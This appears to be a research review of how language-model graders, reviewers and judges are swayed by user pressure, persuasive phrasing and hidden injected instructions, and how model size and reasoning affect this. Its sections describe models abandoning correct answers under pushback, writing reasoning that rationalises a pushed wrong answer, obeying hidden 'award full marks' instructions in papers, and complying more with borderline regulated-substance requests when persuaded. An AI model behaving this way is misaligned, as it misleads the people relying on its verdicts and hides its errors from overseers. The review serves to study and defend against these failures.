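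Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, do distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally, a second argued forcefully for a wrong one, and a third read both, chose one, and rated its confidence. They did this with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and with length limits from 30 to 300 words.

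Their main measure gives more weight to confident mistakes. If c is the judge's confidence in each verdict:

weighted override rate = (sum of c over wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts)

A judge that gets 3 of 10 questions wrong has a plain override rate of 30%. If its confidence is 0.8 on the wrong verdicts and 0.4 on the right ones, the weighted rate is 2.4 / 5.2, or about 46%. In the experiment, the confidence c combined the judge's own rating with the probability it gave its verdict.

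Most of the models did best when each side had 90 to 120 words. With longer arguments, Mistral 7B's confident mistakes increased again, while those of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 stayed comparatively low. This seems to favour the larger model, although Phi-4 also remained fairly confident when it was wrong, which makes its errors harder to catch.

The design can't show whether smaller judges are easier to mislead, because the same model fills every role. When the judge is larger, so are the models arguing for the wrong and right answers. If Phi-4 does better, it may be a better judge, or it may write clearer explanations of the right answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing different models as persuader and target.

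De Marez and colleagues cite an older experiment by Anagnostidis and Bulian in which larger Llama 2 chat models were more easily influenced by explanations attached to multiple-choice answers, the opposite of the pattern in the endorsement results. Together with the small shifts of Qwen's 1.8B model, this suggests that a model needs some ability before an argument can persuade it. Two results from old models are weak evidence, but they are a good reason not to assume that findings about bare endorsement also apply to arguments.

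### Why sycophancy once seemed to grow with size

In 2022, Perez and others tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were more sycophantic. Wei, Huang and colleagues then checked this on Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), using the same three sets of questions, about politics, philosophy and research on language processing. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion one. Instruction tuning also raised it, by 26.0% for the smallest model.

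Perez and others' 2022 finding that sycophancy increases with model size does not hold for all models. OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy on one of the same sets of questions, and no increase with size. Yet researchers still cite the finding as a general rule. Duszenko and colleagues did so in a 2026 study of science questions with right answers, whereas Perez and others had asked for opinions.

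That difference explains much of the apparent conflict. When Wei and colleagues removed the user's view from the prompts, the models did not favour the answers that would have matched it. De Marez and colleagues would say the truth margin on such a question is about zero, because there is no true answer for the model to favour. Even slight pressure then decides the answer. Larger models resist false arguments mostly because their truth margins are larger, so they lose their main advantage on matters of opinion.

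Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. If the user gives a long description of themselves and their politics, a very small model may fail to connect it with the question at all. Larger models may therefore seem more servile partly because they understand more of the prompt.

Changes in training probably account for some of the rest. The tuned PaLM models became more sycophantic with size on the opinion questions, whereas the recent tuned models in the experiment by De Marez and colleagues became less responsive to pressure. The two experiments also used different questions, so their results don't show how much of the change is due to better training.

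An older result is harder to reconcile with the newer ones. Wei and colleagues also showed the tuned PaLM models 2,500 absurdly wrong sums. When the prompt included no user opinion, all but the smallest rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too, including the one with 540 billion parameters. Their near-perfect accuracy without a user opinion shows that the larger models favored the right answer, but not by how much. The prompt also asked for the model's opinion of the claim, which may have made arithmetic look like a matter of taste. Wei and colleagues suspect that the tuning data did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

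### What size alone predicts

The smaller of two instruction-tuned models from the same family is likely to give up a correct factual answer more often when a user asserts a wrong one. The difference is probably largest when the smaller model has well under 10 billion parameters. Above that size, doubling the number of parameters helps much less. The evidence comes from open models, so it supports few conclusions about closed frontier models.

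Size is a weaker predictor across model families. In the analysis by De Marez and colleagues, size, tuning and family together explained about 59% of the variation in worst-case flip rates, with a wide margin of error. Size, including the way it changes the effect of tuning, accounted for about 63% of the explained variation, or roughly 37% of the total. Someone choosing a small reviewer would therefore learn more from testing it under pressure than from looking up its parameter count.

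Size alone predicts very little on subjective questions. Among the older models, larger ones were more agreeable, and none of the newer size comparisons described here repeats that test on questions without a right answer. A larger reviewer should therefore be safer for checking whether a date or a sum is correct, but it may be just as likely as a small one to adopt the asker's view on which of two competent essays reads better.

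## Does reasoning before answering protect a reviewer?

Reasoning usually makes a reviewer harder to talk out of a right answer. But a reviewer that reasons can still be persuaded, and it can then use its reasoning to make a wrong verdict look well supported. The evidence that reasoning helps is cleaner than most of the evidence about model size, because researchers can test some models both with and without the reasoning they normally write before answering.

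### Switching the thinking on and off

Zhao, Li and colleagues had seven models try to persuade one another in pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B each took part both with and without thinking, which made ten versions in all.

The factual questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions. The researchers gave the persuader a wrong answer and told it to assume the answer was true and convince others of it. The target had already answered the question correctly. It then read the persuader's text, presented as another participant's contribution, and replied with a single letter. The opinion questions used 1,000 claims that a model could support, oppose or stay neutral on. The persuader succeeded if it moved the target one step, for example from support to neutral.

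Models that scored lower on a mathematics benchmark were easier to persuade, while the persuader's score made much less difference. On factual questions, targets that thought before answering were persuaded less often, by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument and 10.4 points when it also sent its thinking.

These effects are modest, and the design could distort them in either direction. A target without thinking had to reply immediately with one letter and couldn't check anything first, whereas many graders write comments before they give a score. That would exaggerate the benefit of thinking. But the thinking versions probably got more hard questions right at first and so faced a harder test, which would understate the benefit. The right answer was also always option A and the persuader's was always option D. Swapping them changed the rates but not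 the pattern across models.

Thinking protected against persuasion on matters of opinion with some persuaders but not others. In a smaller test, targets rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far each target moved toward the persuader's position. When Qwen 2.5 7B was the persuader, Hunyuan-7B moved 87% of the way without thinking and 53% with thinking. When the persuader was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, Hunyuan-7B moved 79% of the way with or without thinking.

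*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that thinking made a bigger difference. Qwen3-32B faced eight rounds of pushback, such as doubt, insults and appeals to consensus. On general-knowledge questions, it abandoned 30.1% of its right answers without thinking and 12.0% with thinking. On harder questions, the rates were 37.1% and 17.5%. Thinking may have helped more here because the pushback contained no real arguments, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

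Models without a thinking mode can write out their steps when asked. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models this way. Each prompt included a wrong answer, presented as either the user's own guess or a professor's suggestion. The table shows how often models adopted that answer on questions they had otherwise answered correctly.

| Model | User's guess, direct answer | User's guess, steps first | Professor's suggestion, direct answer | Professor's suggestion, steps first |
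|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Five of the six models improved, and Qwen 2.5 7B ended up resisting better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got worse. So a small reviewer that works through a question can be harder to sway than a more capable one, at least on questions the small one can already answer. But reasoning first isn't a dependable fix. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt helped less than a built-in thinking mode, and in another experiment such a prompt raised the false positive rate of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

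### Reasoning helps most when there is something to check

The best explanation so far, from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), is that reasoning protects a model by letting it check the claim the user is pushing. The researchers gave 200 questions to eight models with reasoning switched off. After each model answered, a scripted user pushed a particular answer in three more messages. Some versions added a fallacy or an emotional appeal, but these worked no better than plain repetition.

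The most informative questions were logic puzzles, such as using a list of clues to work out who owns which pet. For each wrong answer, the researchers computed the smallest number of clues needed to rule it out. One clue might show that the Dane doesn't own the dog, while ruling out another wrong answer to the same puzzle might require combining a dozen clues. Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16.

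Yang and colleagues then split the persuasion rate by whether the model could reliably solve the puzzle. On puzzles that needed at least four clues, models gave in 3.5% of the time if they could and 35.5% of the time if they couldn't. Most of the failures therefore came from models that had no sound answer of their own and followed someone who sounded certain.

If that is right, a model that reasons well enough to solve the puzzle should stop adopting the user's answer. The researchers reran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. The share of harder puzzles GPT-5.6 Luna solved rose from 24.4% to 98.1%, and its adoption of the user's answer fell from 12.5% to zero. Claude Sonnet 5's share solved rose from 69.9% to 100%, and its adoption fell from 19.2% to zero. Across all the puzzles and equation problems, neither model adopted the user's answer in any of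 1,196 conversations.

The 19.2-point fall in adoption for Claude Sonnet 5 shrinks to 7.8 points when we count only the conversations it finished under both settings. On 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and equation systems, some of its replies ran past the 64,000-token limit, and the researchers left those replies out. Reasoning at this length can also use up the money saved by choosing a small reviewer.

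Reasoning had a less consistent effect on personal choices, which have no right answer, than on the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's choice in 44.2% of conversations without reasoning and 25.2% with it, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at about 90% either way. For a reviewer, checking a calculation is more like solving the puzzles, while judging whether an essay is moving is more like assessing the personal choices.

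This may also explain an apparently contrary result. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked three reasoning models and three non-reasoning models whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, then told each model that its answer was wrong. The reasoning models abandoned a right answer in 17.3% of trials and the others in 21.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the text of a hotel review gives a model very little to check, and the models' first answers were right only about 60% of the time.

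Jittham's figures also don't fit together well. With only two possible answers, the fall in accuracy should equal the share of harmful changes minus the share of helpful ones. Jittham reports 19.4% and 6.1%, which implies a fall of 13.3 points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points. Separate runs for the baseline could explain some of the gap. I would give this experiment much less weight than the puzzles.

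### When the persuader shows its reasoning

Reasoning can also help a persuader. In the experiment by Zhao, Li and colleagues, persuaders that sent their thinking along with their argument raised the persuasion rate on factual questions by about 21 points on average, at least twice what targets gained from thinking. When the persuader's thinking was kept private, the average persuasion rate changed by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. The researchers suspect that thinking first may introduce doubts about the wrong answer into the persuader's argument.

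The earlier substitution test, which replaced the persuader's thinking with padding and other text, helps explain why visible thinking is persuasive. Hunyuan-7B was the persuader and Qwen 2.5 7B was the target.

| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's real thinking | 65.8% |
| Blank padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
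| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Blank padding raised the persuasion rate by more than four-fifths as much as real thinking did. In a follow-up, 20 tokens of padding gave a persuasion rate of 47.0%, barely above the rate with none, and 1,000 tokens gave 67.8%. Repeating the conclusion mattered less than it appears to in the first table. One extra statement of it, surrounded by padding, gave a rate of about 73%, and stating it ten times made almost no further difference.

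The last row is harder to interpret because the substitute thinking came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model, which may have detected that the answer was wrong and included that in the thinking. In that case, the target responded sensibly to a good objection. Zhao, Li and colleagues take the row as evidence that flawed or conflicting reasoning makes a message less persuasive.

The substitution test involved only this one pair of models, and the target had no thinking mode. It shows a strong length bias in a small model that answers immediately, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer that reasons first has the same bias.

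The researchers also examined Qwen 2.5 7B's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of processing. In the final layer, each token of the persuader's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention, and each token of the explanation received 0.03%. Hiding the conclusion from the model undid the persuasion, but it also hid which answer the persuader wanted, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

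The researchers added a warning to the prompt that told target models to identify misleading statements in the other participant's message, explain why those statements should not count, and only then answer. This lowered the persuasion rate for several models. The warning also let them write before answering, so some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues caution that the same instruction can make a model reject useful corrections.

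Arguments also change as they pass from one model to another. In the chain experiments, a persuader argued with an intermediary, which then argued for whatever answer it now held. On factual questions, passing through the intermediary often weakened the original argument. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B (thinking off) 54.2% of the time directly but only 19.6% through Llama 3 8B. A drop is unsurprising because the argument usually has to succeed twice. If each step worked half the time, independently, both would work a quarter of the time.

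Opinions behaved differently. Here Llama 3 8B was the first persuader and DeepSeek-R1 the final target, with up to three small models in between.

| Intermediaries | Persuasion rate, opinions | Persuasion rate, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| One | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Two | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| Two, in the other order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Three | 21.2% | 5.7% |

Passing an opinion through two small models nearly tripled its effect on a strong reasoning model. Zhao, Li and colleagues suggest that the intermediaries restate the argument in a style that better suits the final model, but they didn't test that explanation directly. Swapping two intermediaries reduced the effect, so the result depends heavily on which models are in which positions. Even so, a reasoning model that resists the original persuader can still be persuaded through intermediaries.

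### Persuasion that works on reasoning models

Ordinary social persuasion still makes reasoning models more likely to comply with objectionable requests. For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Each conversation included a request for help making one of six regulated substances. Half of the prompts used one of seven classic principles of persuasion, and the other half were neutral versions of similar length and tone. Compliance averaged 35.3% with the neutral prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

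Compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment, which builds on something the model has already agreed to, raised compliance the most, from 47% to 83%. Unity, an appeal to a shared identity, raised it from 23% to 45%. Liking and reciprocity each added only about 7 points. However, compliance with the neutral prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the setting in which they placed the request, a wider spread than the average effect of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues rightly warn against reading the figures as a ranking of the principles.

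The starting rate is weak evidence of how these models normally behave, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. They did this because persuasion can't show an effect on a request that a model never grants. The increase therefore measures how persuasion affects borderline requests.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by the same group, found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, a small model without reasoning. Persuasion raised its compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, or about 39 points, compared with 16 in the later experiment. This comparison doesn't show that reasoning reduced the effect, because too much else changed. The later experiment tested newer models from three companies. It used six different substances, while the earlier one combined a request for an insult with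 one for a regulated drug. It also used a three-level scale, because newer models often give partial answers.

Meincke and colleagues mention the easier insult request as one reason for the larger effect in the earlier experiment. That can't explain much of the difference, because compliance rose by close to 39 points for both requests. It went from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug, according to a news report, *These psychological tricks can get LLMs to respond to "forbidden" prompts*. The smaller effect in 2026 could come from reasoning, better safety training, the choice of substances or the new scale. Only a test of the same models with reasoning switched off could separate these explanations, and the 2026 experiment didn't include one. It shows that reasoning models can still be persuaded, but not how much reasoning protects them.

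A reasoning model with better answers doesn't always hold on to them more firmly, either. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put nine reasoning models through eight rounds of pushback and compared them with GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning. Eight were steadier than GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest initial accuracy, 94.9%, but averaged 86.3% during the pushback, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's open-weights model GPT-OSS started lower, at 88.7%, but averaged 98.5%.

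In all of these experiments, someone openly pushes the model. A reviewer may also have to notice a problem that nobody points out. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tests this with self-contradictory mathematics problems, where the right response is to say that no valid solution exists. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, accepted the contradictory problem in 36.03% of cases. Leaving out cases beyond the model's competence raised the figure to 70.24%.

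That last number complicates Yang and colleagues' explanation. Their models mostly gave in on puzzles they couldn't solve, whereas GPT-5.2 often accepted contradictions in problems it could handle. The difference may be that an explicit challenge identifies the claim to check. A model given a problem to solve has less reason to check whether the problem makes sense. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* also reports that training on human preferences made this failure more common, so more reasoning may not be enough if the training rewards going along with the request. A grader faces the same danger when a solution starts from a plausible but false assumption and follows correctly from there.

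### When the reasoning hides the mistake

Written reasoning should make a reviewer easier to supervise, because a person can read why it accepted something, but a persuaded model can also write a justification for the answer it was pushed toward. In an example from Zhao, Li and colleagues, the target model was asked which animal most influenza pandemics come from. The persuader argued that the answer was humans, because a virus has to adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. In its reasoning, the target repeated this argument, gradually shifted from where the viruses originate to where they adapt, and settled on humans. Each step sounds reasonable, so a reader who doesn't go back to the question could easily miss the mistake.

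Feng and colleagues sorted such cases by type. On factual questions, the most common problem was inconsistency: the model's reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and then the model abruptly gave the suggested one. Calculation errors and invented facts were less frequent but more worrying, because they made the wrong answer appear to follow from the reasoning. On questions of opinion, models mostly listed the advantages of the suggested side and left out its drawbacks.

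The reasoning was much the same in length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone whether or not the prompt contained a suggestion. Even when reasoning led a model back from the suggested answer to its own, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. A supervisor who searches the reasoning for signs of influence would therefore miss many cases, although the reasoning does sometimes mention it. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up".

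It also matters whether the reasoning produces the verdict. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied five reasoning models that answer questions about images. On questions the models had first answered correctly, they adopted a wrong answer suggested by a user 17% to 60% of the time on average. The researchers then took mathematics questions on which a model had given in, restored the reasoning it had written without pressure, and let it answer again. The model then answered correctly 79.2% of the time. In those cases, at least, pressure seems to have worked mainly by changing the reasoning.

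*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* reports the opposite pattern. In about half of the cases where Qwen3-32B first abandoned a right answer, its thinking still reached that answer and only the final reply was wrong. In one example, the user asked whether the model was sure. The model worked through the question again, confirmed its original choice, and then replied with a different option. GPT-4o checked 100 such cases and agreed in 86 that the thinking had reached the right answer. It found the thinking unclear in 13 and disagreed in one.

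The type of question probably explains some of the conflict. On school arithmetic problems, where the answer is the last line of the calculation, only 8 of Qwen3-32B's 25 first wrong answers (32%) followed correct reasoning, though that is a small sample. A multiple-choice letter can more easily contradict the reasoning before it, and presumably so can a grade or a decision to accept.

Anyone who compares the reasoning with the verdict can see this kind of mismatch, but that comparison wouldn't expose a wrong answer with a convincing justification. Correcting the mismatch automatically is harder. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its reply to match its thinking, the general-knowledge answers got worse in 56% of the affected cases and better in only 13%. After several rounds of pressure, the thinking contained both the right option and the user's wrong one, and the rewritten reply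 often used the wrong one. A fresh review that leaves out the earlier conversation would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't protect against persuasive text in the submission itself.

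## Are larger models harder to sway when they grade work?

Size alone does little to protect a grader from persuasive wording in a submission. Some companies' newest models, including the small ones, resist hidden instructions much better than older models.

### Persuasive phrasing in wrong solutions

The maths-grading experiment by Hwang and colleagues gives the most direct comparison of how rhetoric sways models of different sizes. GPT-4o wrote solutions to as many as 540 problems from six collections, ranging from simple word problems to university mathematics, each with a deliberate error in arithmetic, logic or notation. The 14 judges scored every solution with and without a persuasive sentence, returning only a number.

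Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much safer. They point out that persuasion raised the scores given by Llama 3.1 70B more often than those given by the 8B version, and the scores given by GPT-4o more often than those given by GPT-4o mini. Yet they also call GPT-4o the most robust model they evaluated. By number of score increases, that is true only among the four judges in the main results. Each judge has 42 results, one for every pairing of a persuasion technique with a problem collection. GPT-4o's average score rose in 14 of them, compared with 30 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 34 for GPT-3.5 and 40 for Qwen 2.5 14B. The average score from GPT-4o mini, which appears only in the appendix, rose in 11, the fewest of all 14 judges.

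Averaging the 42 results in different ways changes the picture again:

| Judge | Results in which the score rose | Average rise in those results | Average change over all 42 | Average movement in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 2.0% | −0.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 1.2% | −1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 1.3% | +0.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 1.8% | −1.2% | 2.8% |

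If persuasion had no effect and scores only varied randomly, they would rise in about half of the 42 cases. For three of these four judges, they rose in fewer than half, so persuasion lowered the writer's marks on average. Llama 3.1 8B looks more robust than the 70B model mainly because it often marked persuasive solutions down, by 13% in one case where the solution claimed an expert's approval. This doesn't help a cheat, but it could lower the marks of an honest student who mentions that a tutor checked the work. Counting both increases and decreases, the 70B model was steadier than the 8B model, but GPT-4o was still slightly less steady than GPT-4o mini.

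Persuasion backfired elsewhere too. GPT-4o lowered its scores on all six collections when a solution claimed that most people agreed with it. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 models play jurors in criminal cases and found that an emotional statement from the defendant could hurt the defence.

The Qwen 2.5 models cover more sizes within one family. The table shows the average change in score for two of the techniques.

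| Qwen 2.5 judge | Claim of expert approval | Claim that the judge favoured similar work before |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | +8.6% | +3.7% |
| 3B | +5.4% | +8.5% |
| 7B | +3.4% | +7.9% |
| 14B | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| 72B | +0.9% | +4.0% |

Claims of expert approval sway judges steadily less as the judges get larger. De Marez and colleagues found the same pattern when they put similar claims to models answering questions. Appeals to a judge's past verdicts show no such trend, possibly because a judge has no record of those verdicts, so a large one can't check the claim any better than a small one. A conclusion about size and persuasion therefore depends on which technique the researchers choose.

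The smallest models can be swayed far more than these averages suggest. No technique raised a score by more than 8% among the four judges in the main results, but Llama 3.2 1B raised its average score on competition problems from 3.07 to 4.69 out of 5, or 53%, when the solutions claimed an expert's approval. That collection has only 40 problems, and the same claim moved this judge's scores by 5% or less on the other five collections.

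In further tests on Qwen 2.5 14B, Hwang and colleagues found that combining two persuasion techniques raised scores by up to 10.6%. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the inflation worse, because the persuasive sentence often ended up in the judge's justification.

### How generous the judge was to begin with

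Before any persuasion, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions in the MATH collection an average score of 4.20 out of 5, and Qwen 2.5 72B gave them 3.48. This 0.72-point gap between the graders was larger than the effect of any of the seven persuasion techniques on that collection. The most effective technique raised GPT-3.5's average by 0.25 points and Qwen's by 0.11.

A high starting score also hides part of the effect of persuasion. GPT-3.5's score could rise by only 0.80 points, so its rise of 0.25 used 31% of the available room, while Qwen's rise of 0.11 used 7%. As percentages of the starting score, the rises are 5.9% and 3.2%, which makes the two judges look much more alike.

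Larger models aren't consistently more or less generous either. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same solutions 4.09 and the 8B model gave them 3.89, while GPT-4.1 mini was the strictest at 2.67. It's hard to say whether these scores are right, because the judges were also supposed to reward clarity and completeness, which a wrong solution can have. Since the experiment included no correct solutions, GPT-4.1 mini may have been good at finding errors or simply harsh.

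### Hidden instructions in papers

A Wharton School grading study, *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), found a far larger gap between models. The study ran about 40,000 trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. Models scored each paper from 0 to 10 on a rubric that kept typical scores near the middle, leaving room for scores to rise. Some copies contained a hidden instruction to award full marks. The researchers varied the instruction's length and position, and repeated every combination ten times.

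The instructions raised the scores given by three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark. They raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 points, or two marks. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the frontier models, with scores that rose by more than 10 points when a long instruction appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. An instruction at the end had little or no effect on it. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed under any condition.

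GPT-5.2 resisted injected instructions about equally well with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low, so its resistance doesn't seem to come from working through the paper first. Teachers also got little warning, since the frontier models mentioned an injected instruction in only 1.4% of trials and GPT-4o mini never did.

Wanjura and colleagues conclude that smaller models remain a significant risk, whereas Hwang and colleagues see little benefit from size. Both experiments tested GPT-4o mini. Persuasive phrasing raised its scores less often than any other judge's, but hidden instructions moved it most. Its susceptibility therefore depends on the method used. A hidden instruction is a command, so a model can be good at discounting bad reasons and still follow it.

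The two experiments also differ in which models they compared. Hwang and colleagues compared large and small models of the same generation, while Wanjura and colleagues compared one small model from 2024 with three flagships from late 2025, so their models differed in size, age and training against injected instructions all at once. Separating the effects of these factors requires testing small models that are also new.

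### New small models as peer reviewers

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review 898 papers from three AI conferences, once in the original form and once with an added instruction that a human reader could not see. They then counted how many ratings rose among the papers that each model had first rated below 8 out of 10. The ranges below cover the three conferences.

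| Model | Released | Papers first rated below 8 | Share of those whose rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 28–70% | 26–96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 3–7% | 38–100% |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 9–48% | 29–46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 53–100% | 9–13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 13–44% | 73–74% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 6–29% | 36–78% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 88–97% | 7–13% |
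| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 99–100% | 8–22% |

GPT-5.4 mini was nearly as resistant as the full GPT-5.4, and the instruction never raised any of its ratings to 8. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, did about as well, so small models can be highly resistant. New models can still be easy to sway, though, as Gemini 3 Flash gave way about three times in four. The larger of the two Qwen models did better at all three conferences despite being older, so size may still help when a developer has not trained a model specifically against such instructions.

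Li and colleagues counted every rise in score and did not test a harmless extra line for comparison, so ordinary variation may account for some of the rises in the most resistant models. The models were also tested on different papers. Llama 3.3 70B rated at least 93% of papers at 8 or above with no instruction, which left at most about 20 papers per conference for its test. GPT-4o mini's rate ranged from 26% at one conference to 96% at another under the same instruction, so a single rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

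An earlier peer-review test, *When Reject Turns into Accept* by Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), used a wider range of attacks and found no simple link between size and vulnerability among eight open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3 30B barely changed its scores under most attacks, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 27B was among the most vulnerable. Sahoo and colleagues also report that GPT-5 was steadier than GPT-5 mini, which they attribute to how developers compress large models into small ones. That explanation is based on score increases of less than 2 points on a 35-point scale, and no attack increased the share of papers that either model accepted. Google's models showed the opposite pattern. In a sample of 50 papers, acceptances rose by up to 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 4% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

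### Code review and the difference between strict and discerning

Code review can test reviewers on both good and bad work. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 247 files with a known security flaw and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. One prompt was neutral, while another firmly stated that the file did not contain that type of flaw. The last column shows the share of flawed files a model flagged minus the share of fixed files it flagged, which is a simple measure of how well the model tells the two apart.

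| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral → told safe | Fixed files flagged, neutral → told safe | Difference in points, neutral → told safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.4 → 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 1.6 → 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 2.7 → 13.0 |
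| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 1.7 → 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 7.7 → 17.6 |

GPT-4o mini could not tell flawed files from fixed ones under either prompt. It flagged almost every file until the prompt said the code was safe, and then it flagged almost none. The false assurance raised its threshold for flagging a file but did not make it worse at telling the two kinds apart, which it already could not do. Results from the flawed files alone are therefore misleading, because they make it seem to go from an excellent reviewer to a useless one.

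After the assurance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 missed more flaws, but their rate of flagging fixed files fell even more sharply, so they distinguished flawed files from fixed ones better. This doesn't justify misleading a reviewer, since a missed security flaw usually does more harm than a false alarm, but it shows that the stronger models had some knowledge of the code. Even for them, a high neutral detection rate overstates what they knew. Alexopoulos and colleagues read the explanations for correctly flagged files and found that 46% of those from Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku described a problem unrelated to the real flaw. Some alarms on fixed files may also have been justified, because a file can contain other flaws.

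*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also compares ordinary plausible explanations with deliberately persuasive ones, using judges that assess answers about images. Both kinds shifted the judges' assessments about equally on average. A reviewer may therefore need protection from sincere mistakes as much as from manipulation.

### When two advocates argue

A weak judge can look especially independent when it hears both sides. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 set-ups of models as judges, using arguments from four AI advocates of differing skill. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of their n cases against each other, they measure the judge's persuadability as:

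p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score p is 0 when each advocate wins 50 of 100 cases, meaning the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.25 when one advocate wins 75. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score of the 20 set-ups, at 0.08 to 0.09. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, scored between 0.10 and 0.12.

Suttle and Lillis then swapped the order of the two sides. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in 58% of cases, about what coin tosses would produce, while GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 14% to 17%. In another test, the judge first decided a case alone and then read a single argument for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano reversed its first verdict about 80% of the time, compared with 6% to 19% for GPT-5.1. The small model had seemed hard to persuade because it could not identify the better of two arguments.

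The real judges had split on these cases, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, but a verdict that depends on the order of the arguments is harder to defend.

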